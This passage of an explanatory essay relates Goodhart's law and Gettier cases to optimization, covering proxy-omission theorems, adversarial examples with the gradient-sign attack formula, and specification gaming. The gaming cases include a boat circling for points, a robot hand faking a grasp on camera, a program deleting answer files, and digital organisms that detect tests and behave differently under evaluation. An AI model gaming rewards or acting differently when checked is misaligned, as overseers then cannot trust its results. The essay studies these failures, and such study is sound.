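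The adversarial version involves another agent with different goals. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The gap cases here are deliberate counterfeits. Other examples are barn façades put up to impress travellers and Volkswagen's emissions software.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four variants of Goodhart's law often occur together. For example, a search might find a way to alter the register and then enter marks no pupil has ever had. So some of the gap cases an optimizer finds will look ordinary rather than bizarre, and will pass for successes until somebody checks whether the goal itself was met.

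### What happens to whatever the measure omits

In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell turned Russell's observation into a theorem, which Neth restates and partly criticizes. Their model describes the world by a list of numbers, one for each feature that affects how good things are, and each number has a minimum. True value depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so a cost function determines which combinations of features are feasible.

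The theorem assumes that the cost rises with every feature, that the proxy score rises with every feature the proxy includes, and that both change continuously. The optimizer moves through feasible states towards the highest possible proxy score. If it settles on a state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there.

If an omitted feature is still above its minimum, lowering it slightly leaves the proxy unchanged and frees some resources. Using those resources to increase a feature the proxy counts would raise the proxy, so the optimizer had not yet reached the highest score. The proof does not depend on chance, since the model contains no uncertainty.

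Neth gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can be negative, and a combination is feasible when 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. True value is x + y, which reaches its maximum of 6.64 at about (3.32, 3.32). But beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximizing the proxy leads to about (4.25, 0), where the true value is 4.25. This outcome has 0.93 more units of happiness than the best point and 3.32 fewer units of beauty.

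Whether this is worse than doing nothing depends on the starting point. It leaves someone who starts at (3, 3), worth 6, worse off, but someone who starts at (2, 2), worth 4, slightly better off. The route also matters if the optimizer can stop early. From (2, 2), it could first raise x to 4 without changing y, which uses up the budget and brings true value to 6. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y, and giving up the remaining 2 units of beauty adds just 0.25 units of happiness. Until the budget ran out, anyone checking would have seen the proxy and the true value rise together.

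Low values for the omitted features are not always harmful. In another of Neth's examples, x + y can be at most 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. If neither feature can fall below 0, maximizing the proxy gives (0, 5), which also has the highest possible true value, 10. This is because each unit of y adds twice as much true value as a unit of x.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore needed a further condition, compactness, to show that optimization does harm. It concerns the set of feature combinations that the available resources allow and that have at least a given true value, ignoring the features' lower limits. This set must be closed and bounded for every level of true value. Roughly, no feature can keep falling forever while others make up for it. The first example meets the condition, because x cannot exceed about 4.32 however low y falls. The second does not. There, x could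 fall to −5 while y rose to 10, giving a true value of 15.

They proved that compactness holds exactly when optimizing any such proxy can drive true value arbitrarily low. Specifically, for any level of true value, there is an omitted feature such that, if that feature's lowest possible value is low enough, optimization eventually pushes true value to that level or below.

Neth objects that this shows too little, because the harm depends on how low the omitted features can go. In the first example, beauty can't fall below 0, so someone who starts at (2, 2) gains. If beauty could fall to −10, the optimizer would end at a true value of about −5.7. Neth also objects that the condition is too demanding, because it excludes any measure of true value that has a lower limit. Compressing the values in the example into the range between 0 and 1 would keep the ranking of outcomes the same, so the optimizer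 would still end up in the wrong corner, but compactness would no longer hold.

Neth proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. The theorem then implies that the optimizer cannot end at any such state. Actual Balance, which is stronger, holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were. The first example meets Minimal Balance from either starting point, but Actual Balance only from (3, 3).

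These conditions fit the example better, and they require only that people can say which outcomes are better, not by how much. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming the harm it is meant to explain. It states that losing the omitted feature would be worse than the present, and the theorem adds that the optimizer will cause that loss. To check whether the condition holds, one has to ask in each case what the proxy omits and how much people would miss it.

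The results also cover only where the search ends, not how fast it gets there, and a weak optimizer may stop long before the harm begins. Neth considers deliberately stopping once true value starts to fall, which in the example would mean stopping at (4, 2). That requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling, which is difficult when people use a proxy because they cannot measure true value.

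### Definitions that hold

The theorem applies to proxies that leave something out. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that some definitions leave out nothing that matters. His *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) begins with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made tiny, useless ones. They switched to total weight, and it made lumps of steel. Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude from this that every measure fails under enough pressure.

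His example is an electronic device that gives off a faint radio signal. To keep an eavesdropper from learning what is happening inside, the designers ensure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the device's internal signals. But the radio signal can still leak information. Suppose an internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio signal is its square. The correlation is zero, yet anyone listening can tell whether the internal signal is 0. A clever eavesdropper will look for patterns like this one, which correlation misses.

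Suppose instead that the two signals have zero mutual information, so knowing one does not reduce uncertainty about the other. Then no method, however clever, can extract anything about the other signal from the radio signal alone. Wentworth calls a definition this robust the "True Name" of a concept, and admits that few people have the skill to find one. It is close to what philosophers would call an intensionally adequate definition, one with no possible counterexamples.

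A reader answered with a counterexample. Suppose the secret is a single bit, and the device's electricity use is another bit, decided by a coin toss. The radio sends 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Neither the radio signal nor the electricity meter alone reveals anything about the secret, but someone who has both can work it out. The designers could require zero mutual information between the secret and everything an eavesdropper can observe, taken together, but they would then have to know what an eavesdropper can observe.

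The definition of mutual information still holds here, but the assumption that silence on the radio keeps the secret safe is wrong. Similarly, a perfect definition of a smile would not ensure happiness. Even when a definition holds up under optimization for the exact concept it expresses, people can still choose the wrong concept for their purpose.

Another reader objected that no physical device has exactly zero mutual information with anything. Wentworth's reply is more useful than the original example because it separates harmless errors from dangerous ones. If the proxy is within ε of the true value for every option, the option with the highest proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best one, since the proxy can underrate the best option by at most ε and overrate the chosen one by at most ε. An error that is small everywhere therefore does little damage, however hard the optimizer searches.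 The danger comes from a proxy that is accurate on familiar options but badly wrong on a few unfamiliar ones.

Optimization finds large errors that inflate a measure's score if any are within reach, so it does not always find a gap between the measure and what it is meant to measure. People can sometimes prove that a measure of a sum or a radio signal has no such errors, but nobody has proved this for a measure of happiness.

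### Caring about diamonds

All these arguments depend on the premise that something is searching for high scores on a test. Alex Turner, another AI alignment researcher, objects in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) that an intelligent agent need not work that way. Turner considers an agent that cares only about how many diamonds a very intelligent person would expect its plan to produce. This agent has a reason to look for plans that the person would overrate. An agent that cared about diamonds themselves would not, because fooling the person produces no diamonds.

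Turner illustrates the difference with two versions of a schoolboy. One wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. As he gets cleverer, he notices that she likes the gym teacher and unconsciously approves of plans that involve the teacher, so he spends more time near the gym. Eventually he finds that if he scribbles certain signs on a blackboard and tilts his head, his model of her judgment gives a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The other boy wants to work hard. He can misjudge what counts as hard work, but he gains nothing by deceiving himself about it, and if he notices a weakness in his judgment, he will want to guard against it.

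On this view, the extreme cases come from a particular design, in which one part of a system, the agent, proposes plans to get high scores from another part, the grader. Turner thinks that making a grader robust to such an agent is extremely hard and also unnecessary.

Critics replied that this moves the problem to how the agent came to care about diamonds. If its trainers sometimes mistook pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewarded it for them, it may care about pictures as well. It would pursue them without meaning to fool anyone, and its trainers would still see an edge case. Or it may have learned to care about pretty, transparent stones, and fill the world with clear quartz.

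They also argued that an agent can test the limits of its own concept without meaning to. An agent that wants as many diamonds as possible will look for more efficient ways of making them, and some of these will introduce impurities. It must then decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, when a lenient answer would greatly increase its output. Turner's defenders answer that such an agent would see the danger and prefer methods that clearly produce diamonds. That seems plausible if the agent reflects carefully on its own values, but that is quite a lot to assume.

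Turner's objection works best against the idea that every capable agent looks for ways to exploit its own standards. It is weaker against the general argument about optimization, because training is itself a search and can select for behavior that exploits the graders' mistakes, even if nothing inside the trained system is looking for them.

The objection also implies that an agent like the boy who wants to work hard would make the errors most like those in Gettier's cases. He will sometimes be wrong because good evidence misleads him, as it misled Smith about the job. If his belief then turns out to be true by accident, that would be a Gettier case that no search had produced.

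For optimizers, the theory predicts that when a measure omits things that use up resources, a strong search should produce cases that are extreme in those respects, and should do so every time it is repeated, without any coincidence. This also applies to cases where a system gets the right result without the right link to it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a feature can be anything people care about, including how carefully a system reasons. If careful reasoning takes effort and the score depends only on the answer, reasoning is an omitted feature, and the theorem predicts that the system will do only as much of it as it needs to get the answer.

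## From 2013: images altered to fool classifiers

Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces were hypothetical, but in 2013 researchers began running comparable searches on real image classifiers. A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of labels. Its rule for "ostrich" works as a definition, though nobody writes it down in words. An image meets the definition if "ostrich" gets the highest probability, and any image that does so without showing an ostrich is a gap case.

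Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such gap cases that differed only slightly from ordinary photographs. They took pictures that the classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choice. They succeeded with every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. AlexNet labelled every picture in one altered set an ostrich. They named such altered images adversarial examples.

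### Following the gradient

The method uses the same calculation as training. A neural network has many adjustable parameters and a loss, which measures how wrong its output is. Training computes the gradient of the loss to find which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, then takes many small steps in that direction. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that the same calculation works on the image. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and makes each pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever increases the loss. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker reduces the loss for that label instead.

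A single step is often enough. In the method that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, every pixel changes by the same small amount ε, and only the sign of the gradient matters:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The attacker wants the classifier to be wrong, and keeps ε, the limit on how much the image can change, small so that people will still see the original object. In this respect the attacker is more like a philosopher looking for a counterexample than a system that only maximizes a score.

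### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means the digit 7 and a negative total means 3. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attack that increases the total most adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative weight. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the total rises by εmn.

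An image of a handwritten digit might have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and the total for a picture of a 3 is −0.5. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total adds 0.01 × 0.1 × 784 = 0.784. The total is now 0.284, so the classifier labels the picture a 7, although each pixel's change added only 0.001.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down. The contributions of 0.001 and −0.001 mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.001 × √784 = 0.028. The sum would have to be 18 times that size to turn this 3 into a 7, which practically never happens. The advantage of search grows with the size of the image. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, a directed change moves the total 388 times as far as a typical random one.

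Experiments show the same contrast. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier mislabelled 1.6% of images of 3s and 7s. After they changed each pixel by 0.25, which was visible but left the digits readable, it mislabelled 99%. Szegedy and colleagues reduced one small network's accuracy to zero with directed changes that averaged 0.058 in size, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same images.

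So adversarial examples are easy for a search to find, but they are so rare among random changes that random testing may never reveal them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues on a network that learned to tell points on one sphere from points on a slightly larger one in a high-dimensional space. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, yet its boundary was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so it would mislabel some points on the spheres. Gettier cases are rare too, but nobody has a gradient to follow to find them.

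Deep networks are not linear, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version tends to cross more of the network's linear pieces than a path in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear near each image. The arithmetic shows how tiny changes can have a large effect, but does not fully explain why real networks are so easy to fool.

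### Pictures of nothing

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped the requirement to stay close to a photograph. They evolved images by making random changes and keeping any image that raised the classifier's confidence in some label. Within 50 generations, this produced images that a digit classifier labelled with at least 99.99% confidence but that people could not recognize as digits. Images evolved pixel by pixel were less effective against a classifier for 1,000 kinds of everyday object, with a median confidence of only about 22%. Images evolved with a method that favours regular patterns had a median confidence of 88%.

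This search is a better model of an optimizer than the attacks on photographs, because nobody was trying to fool the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognizable pictures. The images they got often contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control". Many patterns were repeated across the whole image, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. The search had found the features that distinguish a class and added more of them, since it wasn't rewarded for including the rest of the object. Yudkowsky and Russell had predicted this extreme kind of failure.

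Fooling images also complicate the claim that gap cases are rare before optimization. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random static, and it assigned some digit a probability above one half for 98% of them. Static hardly ever occurs among the images people feed to a digit classifier, but it makes up nearly all possible images.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to repair the digit classifier. They added the fooling images to its training data under a new label, retrained it, and evolved new images against it. After 15 rounds, the search still found fooling images as easily as before, much as new counterexamples kept appearing after each repair to the definition of knowledge. Retraining did help with the 1,000-label classifier, where median confidence fell from 88% to 12%. But that classifier had partly learned to detect the software's style. It also gave the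 new label to 45 of 70 pictures of recognizable objects that people had made with the same kind of program.

### Two explanations from 2019

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be scattered through the space of images in tiny, improbable pockets, which would make each one something of an anomaly. Two papers from 2019 gave more systematic explanations.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that classifiers make mistakes on noisy images. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph typically produces a copy 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54 away from the original. If a linear classifier mislabels 1% of such copies, its boundary must be only 0.23 from the original, more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy, because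 in so many dimensions almost all random directions run nearly parallel to the boundary.

The real networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to this prediction. In one example, random noise moved copies of a panda photograph about 31 units from the original, and a network labelled 0.1% of them "miniature poodle". A search found an image with the same label only 0.19 units away. On this account, any classifier that makes even a modest number of errors on noisy images will also make errors close to the original, where a search will find them, even if its boundary has no strange pockets.

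But this does not explain why networks misclassify noisy images that people would classify correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks rely on patterns that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to indicate the right label. It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker makes the worst small change allowed. Shape is likely to be robust, while a faint texture may be useful but easy to reverse. Because training rewards only accuracy, it does not favor robust features over other useful ones.

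To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, altered each one slightly so that an ordinary network put it in another class, and changed its label to match. A picture that people would see as a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. When they chose the new classes at random, the network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing.

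The alterations might have added a trace of something visible, so a second version of the experiment set each new label from the old one by a fixed rule. Every dog, for instance, was relabelled "cat". A network that learned from visible shapes would then label real dogs "cat" and do worse than guessing. The new network still labelled 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned from faint patterns that carry real information about them.

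Not every adversarial example relies on these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't, and that a new network cannot learn anything general from those examples.

### Accident or system

Rerunning the case, as with Smith's coins, gives mixed evidence about where the errors come from. The same network will mislabel the same altered image every time. A harder test is whether the image also fools a network trained from scratch. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one network, then tested them on another trained on entirely different examples. The second network mislabelled 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the alterations were enlarged by roughly two thirds, it mislabelled 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. So the smallest alterations mostly exploited quirks of the first network, but they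 changed the images in a direction that also caused errors in the second.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) gives stronger evidence of a systematic cause. It describes a single faint pattern that makes a network mislabel most photographs it is added to, which a coincidence about a particular photograph could not explain. The same pattern also works well on other networks.

More recent work looks for the cause inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that no explanation is widely accepted and proposes superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. An attacker can then disturb one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones that overlap with it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is enough to make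 a network vulnerable, but that networks can also be vulnerable without it. The superposition account is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that training a network to resist attacks makes it drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to overlap.

All these explanations count against the idea that an adversarial example is a coincidence like Smith's. They differ over whether the network has a faulty copy of the human category or a different category. The relabelling experiment favours the second view, at least in part, and so supports Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard that two ways of sorting can agree on every training photograph and disagree elsewhere. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether the patterns people miss are real features of the world. If they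 are, the network's category is not simply a mistake, though it is still the wrong one for somebody who wants to find dogs.

### Designing a case that separates two models

To decide between two definitions, philosophers often build a case that fits only one of them. Turri's helpful dog, for example, separates the definition of knowledge as reliably formed true belief from definitions that also require sound reasoning. In *Controversial stimuli* (2019), Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte automated this strategy for models of human vision.

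Golan and colleagues searched for images that model A labels a 7 and not a 3, while model B labels them a 3 and not a 7. An image's score is the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for 7, one minus A's probability for 3, B's probability for 3, and one minus B's probability for 7. If these are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, the image scores 0.8. If both models give 7 a probability of 0.9 and 3 a probability of 0.05, it scores 0.05. They started from random static, followed the gradient of a smoothed version of this score, and kept images that reached at least 0.75.

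When models disagree about an image, at least one of them must be wrong. The search therefore needs no human judgment until the end, when people look at the image and say what they see. An ordinary attack, by contrast, has to assume that a small change doesn't alter the correct label. Philosophers usually have a verdict in mind while they construct a case, and may unconsciously favour stories that support it.

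Golan and colleagues made such images for every pair among nine digit classifiers and showed 720 of them, along with 100 normal digits, to 30 people. When both models had learned only to tell classes apart, the images usually meant nothing to people, so both models were wrong. When one of the two had instead learned to generate or reconstruct each digit, people nearly always recognized the digit that model had chosen. The best model overall was of this second kind, but it predicted people's answers less well than other people's answers did. On normal digits, the models that only told classes apart did better, so testing on those digits alone would have led to the wrong choice of model.

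The method cannot distinguish two models with identical boundaries, and it can miss errors that both models share. Philosophers have the same difficulty when two rival definitions fail on the same case.

### How robust classifiers are now

The most successful defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. In an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a digit classifier's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more, because random noise rarely contains the harmful directions.

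Researchers now usually test defences with AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is the standard tool of the main robustness benchmark. Even good defences fail against some attacks and reduce accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that the ten most robust models on each of its tests were 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the median ordinary model. One robust classifier listed in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) labels 75.0% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 53.6% when AutoAttack may change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range.

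Models that take both images and text are also vulnerable. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribing altered images, such as calling a panda a dog. The attack did not need access to the models' parameters. These examples are selected successes, so they show that such attacks can work but not how often. Better components help. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), models whose image-processing part had undergone large-scale adversarial training were 10 to 12% more accurate under one strong attack than their closest rivals.

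Robustness in this sense is itself a proxy. It requires a classifier's label to stay the same under any change within a small limit, but a person can sometimes alter a few strokes by hand and turn one digit into another without exceeding that limit. A classifier that keeps the old label then passes the test but gets the digit wrong. Golan and colleagues make this point, which is one reason a robust classifier might not sort images as people do.

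*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 disagreement about whether the problem can be solved. Yudkowsky expected that networks trained by gradient descent would keep having errors that a powerful intelligence could find. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, guessed that adversarial training would probably work with large enough networks and enough data. The essay leans towards Christiano's view. The 2026 results are less encouraging, though they don't rule out success with much larger networks.

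### Whether people are fooled too

People usually see the model's error at once. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants who had been told to look for alterations picked out only 42% of the altered images at one strength of alteration and 27.4% at half that strength. Most altered images looked normal to them, so they had no reason to see anything but the original object. Agreement of this kind is much closer to the agreement about Diogenes' fowl than to the divided verdicts on fake barns.

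That agreement weakens when the attacked classifier responds to images more as people do. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes experiments in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo attacked adversarially trained classifiers. They limited the changes to 30 units; two different photographs typically differ by about 130. The changes that altered the classifiers' labels also altered what people reported after seeing the images for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size did not affect people's reports.

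Other evidence supports this. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the alterations that fool many different networks reveals shapes people can recognize, including a frog. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that an audience mostly took an altered image of a house for a road, as the model did, and an altered image of the sea for a mountain. The demonstration used only two images and a short list of possible answers, so it proves little on its own.

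If people and the classifier both see a road, the image may have become a picture of a road, in which case it is not a gap case. But if the question is what the camera photographed, the answer is still a house, and a human glance fails as a test just as the classifier does.

Some disagreements have no clear right answer. In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov considers inputs that people cannot tell apart but that a classifier labels differently. Suppose people can't distinguish two grey patches unless one is at least 10% brighter. In a row of patches where each is 8% brighter than the last, neighbours always look the same, but the first patch can be dark and the last bright. Any classifier that labels some of the patches "dark" and the rest "bright" must give different labels to some pair of neighbours, however it is trained, and nobody can tell by looking at that pair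 which label is wrong.

To spot an error, judges also need to see the input. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) uses imperceptible alterations to make a network add false detail to the medical scans it reconstructs. A radiologist who sees only the finished scan has no original to compare it with.

### Right labels for the wrong reason

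When a classifier labels a panda "dog", the desired outcome is missing because there is no dog in the picture. The case therefore belongs with the plucked fowl and the blocked on-ramp, not with Smith's true belief. But the faint patterns that make these errors possible also produce many correct labels. Golan and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. It would be highly accurate on ordinary photographs. Its correct labels would have a stable cause, as the climber's loosened grip does, but not the link to the animal that people would want.

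A Gettier case is now easy to construct by Zagzebski's procedure. A hiker photographs a wolf with a phone, and the classifier labels it a pet. Normally that would be wrong, but this wolf escaped from its owner that morning, so the label is correct by accident. A search for images that score highly as pets would add the traces of a phone camera, because they raise the score, but it would not be affected by whether the wolf had an owner.

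## From 2016: programs that score well without doing the task

Most adversarial examples come from people who want a classifier to fail. In 2016 AI developers began to publicize unintended failures, in which a program trained to do a task found a way to score well without doing it.

One of the earliest examples comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The game doesn't directly reward progress towards the finish. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that the company's researchers trained to maximize points. They wanted it to finish the race quickly and assumed that the points would reflect this. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could steer in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it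 scored about 20% more on average than human players.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Rewarding only the finished stack taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never stack bricks, so they added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as grasping the first brick. In one version, the arm earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, because the reward was based on the wrong point on the brick. In another, it grasped the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began.

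*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the brick was flipped because the reward measured the height of its underside, which is on top when the brick is upside down. A better specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Both conditions are easy to forget, though they are obvious once mentioned.

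Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the letter of a task's stated objective without doing what its designer intended. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a public list of examples, which had about 60 entries by April 2020. In some, the program exploits a fault in the simulator rather than in the score. One simulated robot that was learning to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem in such cases is an assumption the designer has made about the world, often without noticing, rather than the bug itself. The program has found a situation where that assumption is false.

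### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an attempt by OpenAI and DeepMind to avoid writing scores by hand. A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. The system then looks for a reward function that would explain the person's choices, trains the program on that function, and shows the person new pairs of clips about which it is least certain. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to define.

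In another task, the researchers wanted a robot to grasp objects, but it moved its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The stated objective was in effect to produce video clips that a person watching would prefer, while the intended task was to actually grasp the object.

This case reproduces the first half of a Gettier case. A hand that looks closed around an object is normally good evidence of a grasp, so an evaluator who saw the clip could justifiably believe that the robot had grasped the object, but the belief was false. A philosopher could complete the case by Zagzebski's procedure, which would make the belief true by accident. For example, the object might have snagged on the back of the robot's hand, out of sight, in a way that counts as a grasp.

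The evaluator sees the same picture and makes the same choice whether or not the object is secure, so the snag does not change the reward and training does not favor it. Training also does little to replace the false appearance with a real grasp, which takes more skill and looks no better on the video.

Still, training could make Gettier cases more common without selecting for the luck they depend on. Suppose that before training, the hand hides the object without properly gripping it in 1 clip out of 100, and the object happens to snag in 1 out of 100 of those clips. One clip in 10,000 is then a Gettier case for the evaluator. If training raises the share of misleading clips to 90 in 100 and snags remain equally rare within them, the rate rises to 90 in 10,000. But in 99 of every 100 misleading clips, the evaluator is wrong. An evaluator who has learned about the trick also no longer has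 good reason to trust the view, so even the lucky clips stop being Gettier cases.

The evaluator's bad luck also had a systematic cause, a misleading view that, like the fake barns, would still be there for the next observer. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

### Evolved creatures and programs

Researchers who evolve programs, much as Nguyen and colleagues evolved images, had shared such stories for decades, mostly by word of mouth. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) gathered 32 first-hand accounts. They think the most common source of surprise in their field is probably the difference between what experimenters meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

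In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he scored them by their average speed over the ground during a ten-second life. They evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which was fast enough to score well. Sims fixed this by letting the creatures settle before he measured their speed.

Peter Krcah later wanted creatures that could jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that had started lowest, and one creature became a long pole with a heavy head. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. It scored nearly ten times better than a real jumper.

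This is the pattern Yudkowsky predicted for patches, but other cases fit the prediction less well. An evolutionary algorithm used to repair a faulty sorting program made it always return an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only that the numbers were in order. In another experiment, a program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the test then gave every program a perfect score. The researchers eventually closed these loopholes and got working repairs. William Punch and a group of physicists, however, were searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but the next result violated a different physical law, and they gave up.

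The deleted files produced something close to luck, because one program's action gave the others perfect scores regardless of their own code. If one of those others had happened to work, anyone who trusted the scores would have had a justified true belief that it worked, even though its score had nothing to do with its merits. The search did not favour working programs, since broken ones scored just as well.

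Another experiment more closely resembles Smith's true belief. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The networks that did best ignored most of what they could sense. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could eat the right things without recognizing them, by doing the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. The fault disappeared when the experimenters randomized the order.

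To the experimenters, the match between the alternating order and the right answers was an accident, since nobody had intended it as a clue. But the match lasted for the whole experiment, while Smith's ten coins helped him only once. A search can exploit a coincidence that keeps recurring. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is another example. It could tell two signals apart, but only on the chip where it had evolved and at about the temperature of the laboratory. It relied on manufacturing quirks that no designer would have thought of using.

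Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately programmed their software to do, but no one intended the organisms to do this. Ofria wanted to stop mutations from speeding up replication, so he tested each mutant in isolation and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates still began to rise eventually. The organisms had evolved to recognize the test's inputs, which never changed, and to stop replicating when they encountered them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms began to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and afterwards it still replicated faster half the time.

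### Ten cases compared

Few of these researchers measured how common such behaviour was before optimization, so the table describes what people would ordinarily expect. The judgments about agreement in the table are also informal.

| Case | Why it scores well | What people would ordinarily expect | What is missing | Would judges agree that it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat circles for points, from OpenAI | Targets reappear in the lagoon | Players try to finish | A finished race | Yes |
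| Hand hides the object, from OpenAI | The video shows depth poorly | A hand that seems to hold something does | The grasp | Yes, from another angle |
| Arm flips the brick, from Popov and colleagues | The reward uses the wrong point on the brick | A high underside means a lifted brick | The grasp and the stack | Yes |
| Walker slides along the ground, from Krakovna and colleagues | The simulator has a bug | Moving forward takes steps | Walking, though it does move | Yes, if the task was to walk |
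| Tall creatures fall over, from Lehman and colleagues | Falling counts as speed | Fast creatures have working limbs | Walking or crawling | Mostly |
| Pole somersaults, from Lehman and colleagues | The score follows the block that started lowest | High feet mean a high jump | The jump | Yes |
| Sorter returns an empty list, from Lehman and colleagues | Tests check only the order | A sorter returns the numbers it received | The sorted numbers | Yes |
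| Networks alternate between eating and not eating, from Lehman and colleagues | Food and poison come in turn | Food and poison come in no fixed order | Recognition of food | Only if they see how it works |
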